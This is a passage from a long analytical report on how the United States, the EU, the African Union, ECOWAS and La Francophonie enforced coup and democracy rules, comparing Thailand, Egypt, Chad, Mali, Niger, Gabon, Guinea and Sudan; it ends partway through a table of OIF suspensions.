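Thailand finally voted on 24 March 2019. Polling went smoothly overall, and the main opposition party won the most elected seats. But the military-drafted constitution gave 250 appointed senators a vote on the next prime minister, and Prayuth had their full support. The opposition would have needed many more elected seats than his side to form a government.

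The Congressional Research Service's *Thailand* (2019) describes other advantages for the junta. The junta had tightened censorship, and the election commission did not approve international observer groups in time for adequate oversight. Official results took 45 days to appear. The Asian Network for Free Elections, which did send observers, called the campaign "heavily tilted" towards the junta and its candidates.

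Prayuth's cabinet took office on 16 July, and three days later the State Department notified Congress that aid could resume. In the U.S. Department of State's *Certification Pursuant to Section 7008* (2019), Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified that "a democratically elected government has taken office". Many people in his department had reportedly opposed the certification, according to Coconuts' *US certifies Thailand’s return to democracy*. A Thai activist facing sedition charges wrote in The Diplomat (2019) that Washington was rewarding a government it should have condemned as illegitimate.

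Certifying could be defended. Opposition parties had competed and now sat in parliament, where Prayuth's coalition had a majority of only four seats. He had also lost the absolute powers he held as head of the junta. If the United States had insisted on a fair constitution, it might have had to withhold aid for many years and would have given the generals no credit for a partial opening.

These reasons to welcome the election do not make the government democratically elected in any demanding sense. Voters had put opponents of the 2006 coup in office in 2008, but in 2019 the leader of the 2014 coup stayed on as prime minister, also became defence minister, and owed his position partly to senators the military had appointed. Pompeo's finding was therefore weak on the facts. But the restriction also ended in Mauritania in 2009 and Gabon in 2025 after coup leaders won elections, so the finding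 was not a special favour to a treaty ally.

### The European Union's unsigned agreement

The European Union had agreed the text of a partnership and cooperation agreement with Thailand in March 2013 but had not yet signed it. On 23 June 2014, EU foreign ministers suspended official visits and decided not to sign until Thailand had a democratically elected government, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on Thailand* (2014). The agreement makes democratic principles an essential element, but it was not in force, so the EU was withholding its signature rather than enforcing that clause.

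The EU softened this position before Thailand held an election. In December 2017 its ministers resumed political contacts "at all levels", according to the Council of the European Union's *Council conclusions on Thailand* (2017). They cited Prayuth's promise of an election in November 2018 and the junta's decision to stop prosecuting civilians in military courts for some new offences. They also asked the European Commission to explore restarting free trade talks. Within seven weeks the Thai government had postponed the election. Some Thai democrats concluded that the EU was putting trade first, though at least one activist welcomed the renewed contact, according to Khaosod English's *EU Vows to ‘Re-Engage’ With Thailand, With Conditions* (2017).

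The EU did keep its main condition, and began preparing to sign its partnership agreement with Thailand only in October 2019, after that year's election. It signed on 14 December 2022. Like Washington, it had accepted the 2019 election as sufficient, so its penalty ended while the coup leader, Prayuth, was still prime minister. The European Parliament approved the agreement in June 2023 by 552 votes to 36 (European Parliament, *EU-Thailand Partnership and Cooperation Agreement*, 2023), and the two sides have applied it provisionally since October 2024.

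### A small penalty or a small aid programme?

In 2014 the United States suspended $4.7 million in aid to Thailand, about one ten-thousandth of the two countries' $47.4 billion in trade that year. The Foreign Policy Research Institute called the sum symbolic. Thailand was a middle-income country that received little American aid, and much of that aid was humanitarian or otherwise exempt from the clause. The small sum therefore does not by itself show that Washington gave its ally a token punishment.

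The second explanation fits the aid figures better. Stohl and colleagues compiled American military assistance and arms sales by budget year. The main grants for weapons and training came to about $3.9 million in 2006 and fell to zero in 2007, when the junta was in power for almost the whole budget year. In 2014 officials again stopped both kinds of grant. They enforced the clause properly within its limits, and did not use the ambiguities about who had been in office at the time of each coup to avoid applying it.

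Those limits protected most of the military relationship. The clause restricts aid but does not stop a government from buying American weapons with its own money. New Thai orders through the Pentagon's sales programme rose from $74 million in 2006 to $87 million in 2007, and the value of commercial arms exports Washington authorised rose from $95 million to $146 million. Deliveries under the Pentagon programme fell from $82 million to $46 million but were still worth far more than the grants Thailand had lost.

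The United States also kept its access to bases. In April 2015, eleven months after the coup, American forces used Utapao for earthquake relief in Nepal. Officials could have imposed heavier penalties by refusing arms sales or cancelling Cobra Gold, but chose not to. Their concern for the alliance therefore shaped the measures the law left to their discretion, while the mandatory measures required them to give up very little.

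Losing contact with the United States may have mattered more to Thailand than losing the aid. More than 100 Thai officers had trained in the United States in 2013, and the 2014 suspension ended this training. The trade negotiations that stopped after each coup were potentially worth far more than the aid, though they might have failed anyway. These measures did not bring a quick return to elections. The 2006 junta held one after fifteen months, and the 2014 junta after almost five years.

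### Did the penalties push Thailand towards China?

American officials worried after both coups that China would displace the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argued in February 2015 that this was already happening. China had received a delegation of senior Thai officers a month after the 2014 coup and won approval for a railway linking the two countries, and Prayuth had agreed to closer military ties over the next five years. Thai supporters of the coup, who included some of the country's most pro-Western groups, regarded even small sanctions as an insult. Marciel had played down the danger, and Human Rights Watch called it an "old canard", arguing that the Thai military did not want to become dependent on China.

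Arms purchases did shift toward China, which has been Thailand's main supplier since 2016, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation. Between 2016 and 2022 Thailand received Chinese arms worth $394 million and American arms worth $207 million. It also ordered at least 48 Chinese tanks, and three Chinese submarines for about $1 billion. Exovera's *China and Thailand Deepen Security Cooperation* cites figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute showing that Chinese arms exports to Thailand were five times higher in 2014–2018 than in the previous five years.

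The timing supports the claim, but Thailand received less than $3 million in American military grants in 2013, so losing them could not have forced it to buy submarines elsewhere. If the penalties had an effect, it came through resentment or doubts about the United States' future reliability as a supplier. Nearly nine years after the second coup, Military Times reported resentment in the Thai military and government over American criticism.

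The United States suspended more aid after the 2006 coup than after the 2014 coup, but Thailand did not turn away from American weapons. Its new orders through the Pentagon programme dipped in 2008 and 2009, then grew to $252 million in 2011. The Congressional Research Service found in 2009 that Chinese arms sales and exercises with Thailand had continued and in some cases expanded, but that it was hard to tell whether China had become more assertive. Suspending aid is therefore not enough on its own to cause a shift like the one after 2014. The second junta lasted much longer and faced harsher criticism, and by then China had better weapons to offer.

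Thailand also had other reasons to turn to China. China had sold it advanced weapons since the 1980s and had overtaken the United States as its largest trading partner in 2010, four years before the second coup. South China Morning Post's *Chinese arms* points to low prices and the absence of territorial disputes between the two countries, although it agrees that China filled a gap the United States had left. China still supplied 44 percent of Thailand's major arms imports in 2019–2023, a period mostly after American aid had resumed. Some of these were late deliveries of weapons the junta had ordered, so the figure does not show whether the suspension drove the purchases.

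Thailand also did not replace the United States with China as its patron. South Korea provided 33 percent of its arms imports in 2018–2022, according to the trade publisher GBP. After Germany refused to export the engines for the Chinese submarines, a new Thai government asked China in 2023 for frigates instead, according to *Hedging, Alignment, and Unintended Consequences*. By then the Thai army had begun buying American armoured vehicles. China has joined the humanitarian part of Cobra Gold, but Thailand still hosts the exercise with the United States. The penalties and criticism of 2014 probably sped up an already likely move towards Chinese weapons, but they did not end the American alliance.

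### Thailand and Egypt compared

In June 2014, the month of Marciel's testimony, the United States released $572 million in military aid to Egypt, as Rappler pointed out. That was more than 120 times what it had suspended in Thailand. Congress had by then authorised aid to Egypt despite the coup, so the release was lawful. July 2013 is a fairer comparison, because the same administration was then subject to the same clause. It refused to say whether Egypt had had a coup, but ten months later it acted on Thailand's within a day or so.

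Officials applied the clause to Thailand even though, as in Egypt, long protests had preceded the coup and the army said it was rescuing the country from a crisis. This makes the protests and the claimed crisis less convincing as explanations of the Egyptian decision. Strategic value alone does not explain the difference either, because Thailand lost its military aid despite being a formal treaty ally with an airbase that American planners considered vital.

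American officials applied the clause to Thailand, a valuable partner, but avoided applying it to Egypt. The biggest difference between the two cases was how much the United States stood to lose. In Thailand a few million dollars were at stake, and American forces could keep using the bases. In Egypt the clause would have stopped $1.3 billion a year in military aid, which Washington linked to the peace with Israel and had already committed to American arms manufacturers.

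The United States gave up little by suspending Thailand's aid, which can help explain why it did so in both 2006 and 2014. Embarrassment over its handling of Egypt may have led the Obama administration to act so quickly in 2014, but it cannot explain the 2006 suspension. The Bush administration imposed that one seven years before the Egyptian coup, while Thailand was helping in the global campaign against terrorism.

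## The African Union: Egypt suspended in 2013, Chad spared in 2021

The African Union (AU), an organisation of 55 states, suspended Egypt two days after the army deposed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013. American officials deliberated for three weeks and then declined to decide whether it was a coup. In May 2021 the AU chose not to suspend Chad, where soldiers had taken power in breach of the constitution. Less than three weeks later it suspended Mali.

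The AU's main penalty is to exclude a government from its meetings and votes. It had no large aid programme or arms contracts at stake in any of these cases, so the concerns that deterred Washington from penalising Egypt cannot explain why the AU treated some members more leniently than others.

### The rule and who applies it

The AU uses the term "unconstitutional change of government" for coups and other unlawful ways of taking or keeping power. Its predecessor, the Organisation of African Unity, defined the term in the Lomé Declaration of July 2000. As Serugo and Kahombo explain in *Taking Stock of African Union's Sanctions against Unconstitutional Change of Government*, the declaration covered four events. Three are the removal of a democratically elected government by a military coup, mercenaries or rebels. The fourth is an incumbent's refusal to hand over power after losing a free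 and fair election.

Declarations are not normally binding, but later treaties gave this one legal force. Article 4(p) of the Constitutive Act, the AU's founding treaty, commits members to the "condemnation and rejection of unconstitutional changes of governments". Article 30 bars governments that come to power unconstitutionally from taking part in the AU's activities. Neither article requires the fallen government to have been democratic.

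The AU adopted the African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance in 2007, and it came into force in 2012. The charter added a fifth event: amending a constitution or law in a way that infringes the principles of democratic change of government. Article 25(4) also bars those who carry out an unconstitutional change from standing in the election held to restore constitutional order. Without this bar, a general could seize power, organise an election on his own terms and return to the AU as an elected president.

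The 15 member states on the Peace and Security Council decide whether a breach has occurred. If they find one, they must suspend the state, according to Northeastern University School of Law's *International Community Urges Egyptian Authorities to Respect Rule of Law* (2013). The AU calls these measures "automatic", but governments must first find a breach. In Verfassungsblog's *The Continental Voice* (2021), the political scientist Elin Hellquist counted Sudan's suspension in October 2021 as the AU's 22nd for an unconstitutional change, and found that no other regional organisation had imposed sanctions on its own members so often.

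### Egypt's suspension

On 5 July 2013 the African Union Peace and Security Council (2013) found that Morsi's overthrow did not conform to Egypt's constitution and was therefore an unconstitutional change of government. It suspended Egypt until the country restored constitutional order. No other international body had penalised Egypt by then, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU's suspension of Egypt is defensible, but presents several challenges*.

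The Council based its reasoning on the succession rules in Egypt's 2012 constitution, so it did not have to settle whether the crowds or the army had brought Morsi down. Under those rules, only the prime minister or the speaker of one of the two chambers of parliament could stand in for a president. The army had instead installed the head of the constitutional court, which the constitution did not allow, however many Egyptians had demonstrated.

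Egypt could still point to an inconsistency. A military council took power when President Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011, but the AU did not suspend Egypt. Instead, it recognised the situation as exceptional and expressed solidarity with the protesters. In a note of 9 July 2013, the interim government said the AU had misinterpreted another "popular revolution".

The AU appointed a High-Level Panel of three former African leaders, chaired by Alpha Oumar Konaré of Mali, to talk to all sides. Its progress report, *Rapport intérimaire du Groupe de haut niveau de l'Union africaine pour l'Égypte* (2014), describes how Egypt tried to end the suspension. Egyptian officials expected the panel to visit once and then recommend readmission. When the panel did not, they warned that keeping Egypt out would harm the AU and the continent. In October they declined to arrange further meetings in Cairo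 and suggested that the panel telephone the people it wanted to see.

The panel also consulted governments outside Egypt, including those of the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Turkey. Some welcomed Morsi's removal and wanted the AU to readmit Egypt at once. Others wanted a political process that included his Muslim Brotherhood, and accepted that the AU was applying rules that bound all its members. The AU itself wanted an inclusive transition that ended in free elections, and never asked for Morsi's return to office.

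The political scientists Emmanuel Balogun and Anna Kapambwe Mwaba describe the panel's final report in Almendron's *How will the African Union respond to the military overthrow in Sudan?*. In the report, the panel acknowledged that the AU had to apply its standards to powerful members such as Egypt as well as to weaker ones such as Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau. The AU had done so in July 2013, when it suspended Egypt as promptly as it had suspended Guinea-Bissau the year before.

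### Readmission after Sisi's election

Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, who had led the coup, won the presidential election of May 2014. On 17 June, the African Union Peace and Security Council (2014) lifted Egypt's suspension, citing the country's progress in the "formal restoration of constitutional order", the strong message sent by almost a year of suspension, and the AU's need to stay engaged with Egypt. In the same decision, the Council repeated that the events of July 2013 had been an unconstitutional change of government.

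The panel had recommended readmission, but according to Daily News Egypt's *AU panel commends Egypt's restoration of constitutional order* (2014), it also asked Egypt to open up political competition and to let the African human rights commission assess conditions in the country. The AU readmitted Egypt before it had elected a parliament, giving up the leverage that suspension might have provided over these requests.

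It is less clear whether the bar on coup leaders bound Egypt. Egypt was not a party to the charter, which the Council was still urging it to sign and ratify in June 2014. But the AU's heads of state had adopted the same bar in a 2010 decision. Solomon Ayele Dersso, writing before the readmission in the Institute for Security Studies' *The AU on Egypt* (2014), treated the rule as legally binding from 2010. He rejected a comparison with Mauritania, which the AU had readmitted after its coup leader won an election, because that case came before the bar took effect.

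The Council cited both the 2010 decision and Article 25(4), and stated that Egypt's return did not set a precedent for adherence to them. It did not argue that the bar was inapplicable, and it would not have needed that statement if it had believed Sisi was free to stand. The statement is better read as acknowledging that the AU was setting aside its own rule.

The Council had a serious practical reason for doing so. The AU could not keep Sisi off Egypt's ballot. It could only refuse to accept the result, which would have excluded one of its largest members for as long as he stayed in power. Dersso thought readmission would damage the AU's credibility, but that continued suspension could last indefinitely. If the AU readmitted Egypt, he wanted it to state explicitly that this set no precedent, which it did.

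Egypt's influence probably made that choice easier. Dersso attributed the reluctance to continue the suspension largely to Egypt's "aggressive lobbying". Mahder Nesibu, in Horn Review's *The Egyptian Exception*, also cites Egypt's population, its army, and the Gulf money that made isolation look futile. He goes too far in claiming that the AU "effectively excused" the coup, since it suspended Egypt for almost a year and favoured it only at readmission.

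The panel also proposed guidelines for distinguishing a popular uprising from an unconstitutional change of government. The AU would consider whether the government had become totally authoritarian, whether constitutional remedies had failed, whether the uprising was popular and peaceful, and whether the military had stayed out of removing the government. Egypt in 2013 would have failed the last test. Ten years later the AU still had no settled position, which International IDEA's *A Decade of Popular Uprisings in Africa* (2024) describes as a critical gap.

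### Chad's military council

President Idriss Déby, who had ruled Chad for thirty years, died on 20 April 2021, reportedly from wounds received while leading troops against a rebel force. A Transitional Military Council under his son, Mahamat Idriss Déby, took power the same day. Chad's constitution required the president of the National Assembly to take over temporarily and hold elections within 45 to 90 days. The council instead dissolved the assembly, suspended the constitution and announced an 18-month transition.

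Two days later the Peace and Security Council expressed "grave concern" and urged the army to hand power to civilians. It also ordered a fact-finding mission, which spent about a week in Chad. Egypt was one of the five Council members that took part.

On 14 May the African Union Peace and Security Council (2021) considered the mission's report and decided against suspension. It repeated its "total rejection" of unconstitutional changes of government but did not say that one had occurred in Chad. In effect, it accepted the officers' timetable with conditions. The transition had to end within 18 months of 20 April, no extension would be "acceptable to the AU", and members of the military council could not stand in the elections. The Council also wanted civilians to lead the transition and the army to limit itself to defence.

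The Council gave its reasons openly. The mission had found that Chad was under attack by mercenaries and foreign fighters from Libya, and by jihadist groups around Lake Chad, including Boko Haram. The Council called Chad's role in fighting terrorism in the region "pivotal" and linked Chad's stability to Libya's. It also welcomed the appointment of a civilian prime minister and several opposition ministers.

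This fear was reasonable, because Chad contributed thousands of soldiers to the fight against extremist groups, and a collapse during a rebel offensive could have endangered several neighbouring countries. Nobody had overthrown Déby, so the AU had no elected president to defend and no obvious way to return to the old order.

But the AU had previously suspended countries where soldiers exploited a president's death. In Togo in 2005, as in Chad, a son succeeded his father with the army's support. The Institute for Security Studies' *The AU reneges on its stance against coups d'état* lists Togo and Guinea in its record of AU suspensions. The table compares Chad with these and other cases in which the Council had a reason to hesitate.

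| Country and year | What happened | The AU's response |
|---|---|---|
| Togo, 2005 | President died and his son took power with army support | Immediate suspension |
| Guinea, 2008 | President died and an army captain took power | Suspension within five days |
| Burkina Faso, 2014 | President fell and the army took control | Two weeks to hand over to civilians, which the army did |
| Zimbabwe, 2017 | Army intervened and the president resigned | No suspension |
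| Sudan, 2019 | Army deposed the president after mass protests | Deadlines of 15 and then 60 days, cut short by suspension after soldiers killed protesters |
| Chad, 2021 | President died and a military council under his son took power | Transition of 18 months accepted, no suspension |
| Mali, May 2021 | Vice-president arrested the interim president and prime minister | Suspension about a week later |

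The table also weakens the argument that Chad deserved leniency because it had not been a democracy. PolGeoNow's *AU Suspensions at All-time High* considers that possibility but notes that the AU had not spared other undemocratic countries for that reason. The deadlines for Burkina Faso and Sudan were precedents for patience, but they were much shorter. The Council also told the soldiers in both countries to give up power rather than remain in charge of a transition.

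### Chad and Mali compared

Colonel Assimi Goïta overthrew Mali's elected president in August 2020 and then became vice-president of a civilian-led transitional government. In May 2021 he arrested the transitional president and prime minister, complaining that they had named a new cabinet without consulting him. The AU suspended Mali on 1 June, 18 days after its decision on Chad. Africanews quoted the Congolese political analyst Obambe Gakosso as saying that the Chadian decision exposed the AU's "double standards".

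The cases differed in ways that could justify firmer treatment of Mali. Goïta's coup was his second in nine months, and it broke up the transition meant to undo the first. Chad's officers had not yet broken their promises. The Malian analyst Séga Diarrah also pointed out that Mali had experience of multiparty democracy, while Chad had lived under military rule for decades.

These differences do not explain why Chad escaped suspension altogether. Neither Goïta nor the officers in Chad had removed an elected president that spring, and both had broken the legal rules for succession. Mali also faced a deadly jihadist insurgency, so instability alone did not distinguish Chad. Chad differed in the help its army gave to other countries, which the Council itself emphasised. The AU's rules contain no exception for such help, so sparing Chad was selective enforcement in favour of a strategically valued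 state.

The AU might also have suspended Chad without abandoning it. Hellquist observes that the AU often increases some contacts with a country after suspending it, by sending envoys and mediators. Suspension alone would not have withdrawn Chadian soldiers from the fight against Boko Haram. The Council may still have feared that Chad would retaliate or that a public rebuke would encourage the rebels, but it did not say so in its decision.

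### What became of Chad's promises

The 18-month transition was due to end in October 2022, but the military government did not hand over power, and a committee associated with it added two years. In 2021 the AU had ruled out any extension, yet it did not suspend Chad. It met repeatedly to discuss the transition, and in May 2023 it widened the ban on standing for election to cover all members of the transitional authorities.

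Mahamat Idriss Déby ran for president anyway and won in May 2024. The AU did not observe the vote. In the African Union's *Clarification* (2024), the spokesperson for Moussa Faki Mahamat, the Chadian politician who then chaired the AU Commission, wrote that the transitional authorities had known about the ban and had not wanted observers. She added that Faki could not comment on the results without violating the Council's decisions, and that it was for the Council "to decide on the fate of its decisions". Because the AU had never suspended Chad, the country did not need a vote to be readmitted.

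This outcome makes the original decision harder to defend. In May 2021 the Council could plausibly argue that it was giving a country under attack time to recover. By October 2022 the officers had broken the central condition, and the Council could have suspended Chad without saying that its 2021 decision had been wrong. Its failure to act suggests that Chad's usefulness protected the government from suspension well after the emergency.

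The Institute for Security Studies warned in 2021 that sparing Chad would set a damaging precedent. The institute later argued in *Sanctions and suspensions not necessarily the solutions* that inconsistent enforcement had undermined the AU's legitimacy and encouraged defiance among coup plotters in Mali, Guinea and Niger. It reported that Africa averaged 0.8 coups a year between 2000 and 2019, and that the average had risen to 1.8 by 2023.

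These figures do not show that leniency towards Chad caused more coups. The new wave had begun before Déby died, and Mali's coup of August 2020 was one of its early cases. Suspension did not reliably deter coups either, since soldiers in Sudan, Mali and Burkina Faso staged further ones after the AU had suspended those countries. The claim about legitimacy is easier to support, because critics in Africa did cite Chad as evidence of double standards.

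### Coup leaders return through elections

The AU insisted that Egypt's readmission set no precedent, but it has since readmitted other governments led by the people who seized power. It suspended Gabon a day after the coup of August 2023 and lifted the suspension in April 2025, after the coup leader won a presidential election.

Guinea followed in January 2026. Mamady Doumbouya, who had led its 2021 coup, won the presidential election of December 2025 and took office on 17 January. Five days later the Peace and Security Council congratulated him and lifted the suspension. In *Unconstitutional Change After Constitutional Breakdown*, Saeed and Weldemariam point out that this is hard to reconcile with Article 25(4). The Sudanese constitutional scholar Sami Abdelhalim Saeed describes the sequence of transition, new constitution, election and reinstatement as the model the AU now recommends to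 other suspended states.

No one can say how much Egypt contributed to this practice. The AU had readmitted Mauritania under an elected coup leader before 2010, and it might have done so again elsewhere even without Sisi's election. But the bar was new in 2014, and Egypt was an early and prominent test. If the AU had enforced the bar then, Doumbouya would have had more reason to doubt that winning an election would restore Guinea's seat.

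The AU now seems generally unwilling to enforce its bar on coup leaders, which makes the rule weak but does not show favouritism towards strong states. When Egypt was readmitted in 2014, the decision appeared to be a concession to a powerful member. The coup leaders of Gabon and Guinea later received the same concession, although their countries have much less weight in African politics.

The AU still suspends governments promptly after coups. It suspended Madagascar in October 2025, although protesters there had welcomed the army's intervention. It also immediately suspended Guinea-Bissau in November 2025, after soldiers seized power amid a dispute over election results.

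Saeed and Weldemariam see a "structural inconsistency" between the AU's suspension of Guinea-Bissau and its readmission of Guinea. The two countries were at different stages, which weakens the comparison. The AU also suspended Guinea after its coup and kept it out for more than four years. A fair comparison will be possible if Guinea-Bissau's coup leader wins an election and asks for readmission. Saeed and Weldemariam's stronger criticism is that the AU has no clear criteria for deciding when a country has restored constitutional order.

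### Egypt and the effort to readmit Sudan

Sudan has held no such election. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan dissolved its transitional government on 25 October 2021, and the AU suspended the country the next day. In April 2023, war broke out between Burhan's army and the Rapid Support Forces, a rival armed group. The suspension made it harder for the AU to deal with people who would have to agree to any peace settlement.

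Even before the war began, some neighbouring governments wanted the AU to readmit Sudan. The Intergovernmental Authority on Development, the East African regional bloc, lobbied for readmission in December 2022, although civilians had not regained power, according to the Wilson Center. When Egypt chaired the Peace and Security Council in February 2026, it sought to restore Sudan's membership gradually, through informal consultations with the Council and a return to the AU's technical committees, Saeed reports.

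Egypt was thus asking the AU to accommodate a neighbouring general, twelve years after the AU had accommodated Sisi. Its proposal had a practical justification, since mediators need contact with both sides in a war. But Burhan's government had not held an election, the formal condition that Egypt met in 2014. Despite Egypt's status and its position as chair, the Council upheld the suspension on 12 February because the army still held ultimate power.

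The AU has nevertheless moved closer to Burhan in other ways. It reopened a liaison office in Port Sudan, and a Council delegation under Algeria's chairmanship met him in Khartoum on 16 August 2026. Later that month, Africa Intelligence's *The African Union's unilateral move has shaken the Quintet* (2026) reported that AU Commission chair Mahamoud Ali Youssouf had widened the guest list for talks among Sudanese parties without his fellow mediators. The Quintet consists of the AU, the United Nations, the European Union, the Arab League and the East African bloc. Africa Intelligence judged that this change brought the AU nearer to Burhan's position.

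In October, Burhan asked Burundi's president, then the AU's chair, to restore Sudan's full membership. Sudan's foreign minister said Youssouf was expected to visit for talks on the subject, according to a Sudanese state news agency report in allAfrica's *Foreign Minister* (2026). By then, Sudan had been suspended for almost five years, despite its importance to its neighbours' security. This is evidence that the AU does not spare every state whose stability it worries about.

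### Enforcement among fellow members

The AU acted against Egypt when the United States would not, which contradicts the assumption that Western governments enforce democratic rules and others ignore them. It was able to act partly because suspending Egypt had few drawbacks for the AU and let it keep talking to Cairo throughout.

Hellquist sees another advantage in sanctions among members, which is that a government that has helped to write and accept a common rule will find it harder to dismiss a penalty as foreign interference. Egypt rejected the AU's decision as a misreading of events, but it let the panel visit three times and kept asking for its seat back. It evidently cared about membership, even though the AU could not offer it much money.

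African governments valued Chad because its soldiers protected their borders, just as Washington valued Egypt because of its peace with Israel. When Chad's help seemed important enough, the AU stopped applying a rule that it had applied to both weaker and stronger members. Selective enforcement is therefore not limited to Western powers. The AU was more open about its reasons than the United States had been over Egypt, although it had no legal waiver to justify the exception.

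AU members also have an interest, which has little to do with any one state's usefulness, in enforcing rules against coups more strictly than rules against manipulating constitutions, because strict enforcement against coups protects all of them while strict enforcement against manipulation would threaten many. The charter covers such manipulation, but the Institute for Security Studies found that the AU kept silent when leaders in countries including Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda and the Central African Republic extended their time in power. In July 2021 Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, suspended the constitution and began to rule by decree. The AU did not penalise Tunisia, and the following February its members gave the country a seat on the Peace and Security Council.

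## Niger in 2023 and the Sahel states that left

Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum on 26 July 2023, and its commander, General Abdourahamane Tiani, took power as head of a junta. Bazoum had come to office two years earlier in the country's first peaceful transfer of power since independence. His government was one of the last partners left to Western armies fighting jihadist groups in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Neighbouring Mali and Burkina Faso had each had two coups since 2020.

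Most of Niger's partners penalised it quickly, although they had much to lose by doing so. Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso later left two of the organisations that had penalised them, accusing one of the two of applying sanctions selectively.

### Sanctions and an ultimatum

The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS), a regional bloc that then had 15 members, responded most harshly. On 30 July its leaders gave the junta one week to reinstate Bazoum and warned that they might use force if it did not. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2023) closed members' borders with Niger, banned commercial flights, stopped trade and financial transactions, and froze utility services and the Nigerien state's bank assets. It listed no exemption for food or medicine.

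European governments acted just as fast. The EU's foreign policy chief suspended budget support and all security cooperation three days after the coup (Borrell, 2023, *Niger*). France had 1,500 soldiers in Niger but restricted its aid and backed the ECOWAS sanctions. According to Agence Europe's *EU supports ECOWAS sanctions and suspends all security cooperation with Niamey*, Germany suspended bilateral cooperation on 31 July, the same day the junta accused France of preparing to "intervene militarily".

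ECOWAS nevertheless waited until December to suspend Niger from its decision-making bodies. Until then it called the takeover an attempted coup and recognised only Bazoum, whose representative attended the July summit. A suspension would have excluded the government that ECOWAS was trying to restore. ECOWAS imposed its heaviest penalties while it still denied that the coup had succeeded, so a late formal finding is not always a sign of leniency.

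### Washington waits until October

The United States paused some aid to Niger's government about ten days after the coup. In *Foreign Assistance Programs and Events in Niger*, Blinken (2023) exempted food and humanitarian aid and said security operations to protect American personnel would continue. The State Department did not make its coup determination under Section 7008 until 10 October, 76 days after the coup. Its spokesman, Matthew Miller, said the restriction now covered the nearly $200 million in aid already paused. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a separate American aid agency, suspended its work on a $302 million transport programme.

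The Biden administration had delayed declaring the ouster a coup because of Niger's role in counterterrorism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. declares ouster of Niger's president a coup, suspends military aid* (2023). More than 1,000 American troops were stationed there, and armed drones patrolled the region from Nigerien bases. The United States had spent over $100 million on the base at Agadez alone.

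Harrison (2023), in *Impacts of Section 7008, the 'Coup Restriction', on U.S. Policy in Niger*, argued that this explained only part of the delay. Officials also hoped to reverse the coup, and a determination would have been hard to undo. They had allowed a similar grace period of almost four weeks after Burkina Faso's January 2022 coup. But Harrison warned that the legal argument for waiting would weaken as the junta became established.

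In October, officials said they had urged the junta to restore civilian rule within four months, as Niger's constitution required. They gave up when the junta said it was replacing the constitution and offered no firm timetable.

Section 7008 did not bar American troops from staying in Niger, but they needed the consent of the junta, which a coup determination could have antagonised. However, the new waiver gave American officials less reason to avoid a determination than they had in Egypt's case.

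Army officers in Gabon, in central Africa, deposed President Ali Bongo on 30 August 2023, minutes after the announcement that he had won re-election. The State Department made its coup determination 54 days later, on 23 October, 22 days faster than it had for Niger.

Niger was a clearer legal case than Gabon, where officials could have argued that Bongo was not "duly elected". The US Department of State's *2023 Country Report on Human Rights Practices* notes that many observers thought his victory "highly implausible" and that the public broadly supported the coup. Officials still applied the clause to Gabon. They had called Bazoum democratically elected and had no comparable doubts about him, yet they took longer to reach a finding on Niger.

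The bases probably explain some of the difference. The hope of restoring Bazoum also explains some, because Miller asked Gabon only for a transition to civilian rule, not for Bongo's return. American officials also paused aid sooner in Niger than in Gabon, where they took 27 days. Niger's strategic value therefore delayed the legal finding but did not preserve most of its aid the way Egypt's had in 2013.

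The delay still hurt Washington diplomatically. On the day of Gabon's coup, the senior Republicans McCaul and Risch (2023) complained in *McCaul, Risch Statement on Recent Coup in Gabon* that the lack of a determination left "our regional friends unsure" whether Washington would act on its words about democracy.

American troops stayed in Niger after the determination. Officials said that drone surveillance would serve only to protect them, but acknowledged that the troops also needed to watch for threats elsewhere in the region. In 2024 the junta told them to leave, a year after it had forced out French troops. The more cautious American approach may therefore have delayed the expulsion by some months, but it did not save the partnership. Aid did not give Washington much leverage either. Harrison reports that a Nigerien general whom the United States had trained told the Wall Street Journal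 that if losing American help was "the price to pay for our sovereignty, then let it be".

### Leaving ECOWAS and La Francophonie

Mali and Burkina Faso sided with Niger's junta when ECOWAS threatened force. On 16 September 2023 the three governments formed the Alliance of Sahel States, a mutual defence pact. In December, according to DW's *Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger quit ECOWAS*, ECOWAS demanded a "short" transition to civilian rule before it would ease the sanctions, while Niger's junta wanted up to three years.

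On 28 January 2024 the three juntas announced that they were leaving ECOWAS immediately. In a joint statement, they accused it of betraying its founding principles, threatening its members and serving foreign powers. They called its sanctions "illegal, illegitimate, inhumane and irresponsible", according to JURIST's *Junta-led Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso to withdraw from ECOWAS* (2024). The withdrawal took effect on 29 January 2025.

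Less than four weeks after the withdrawal announcement, ECOWAS lifted its economic sanctions on Niger, reopened the borders and ended the flight ban. It had previously refused to grant such relief without a short transition. ECOWAS's *Final Communique* (2024) acknowledged that Bazoum was still in detention and that the junta had no transition plan. To explain the decision, it cited Lent, the approach of Ramadan, and appeals from humanitarian groups and a former Nigerian head of state. Members of ECOWAS's parliament had asked for relief in November, but DW's *How will Niger benefit from lifted ECOWAS sanctions?* called the withdrawal announcement the likely reason.

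The three states then announced their withdrawal from the International Organisation of La Francophonie (OIF), a Paris-based body of mainly French-speaking countries, on 17 and 18 March 2025. Niger had already suspended cooperation in December 2023, when its spokesman called the OIF "an instrument in the interests of France", according to JURIST's *Niger suspends cooperation with International Organization of Francophone Nations* (2023).

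Mali's letter accused the OIF of "selectively applying sanctions and showing contempt for Mali's sovereignty" (translation from *The OIF in the Face of Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso's Withdrawal*, IRIS, 2025). Burkina Faso said the organisation had become a biased instrument of political manipulation. *L'AES quitte la Francophonie* (Antil, 2025) notes that the juntas often pointed to Guinea, another state under military rule, which the OIF had readmitted six months earlier.

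### How evenly had the OIF applied its rule?

The OIF's democracy clause is in the Bamako Declaration, which members adopted in Mali's capital in 2000. It condemns coups and any other illegal seizure of power, and provides for suspension. The table draws on OIF records, including *Résolution sur la Guinée* (2024) and *Suspension du Burkina Faso des Instances de la Francophonie* (2022). It also draws on two press reports about Mali, Financial Afrik's *Le CPF suspend la République du Mali de la Francophonie* (2020) and L'Union's *La suspension de la Francophonie* (2021).

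| Country | Seizure of power | The OIF's response |
|---|---|---|
| Mali | 18 August 2020 | Suspension after 7 days |
| Chad | 20 April 2021 | No suspension |
| Mali | 24 May 2021 | Suspension after 10 days |
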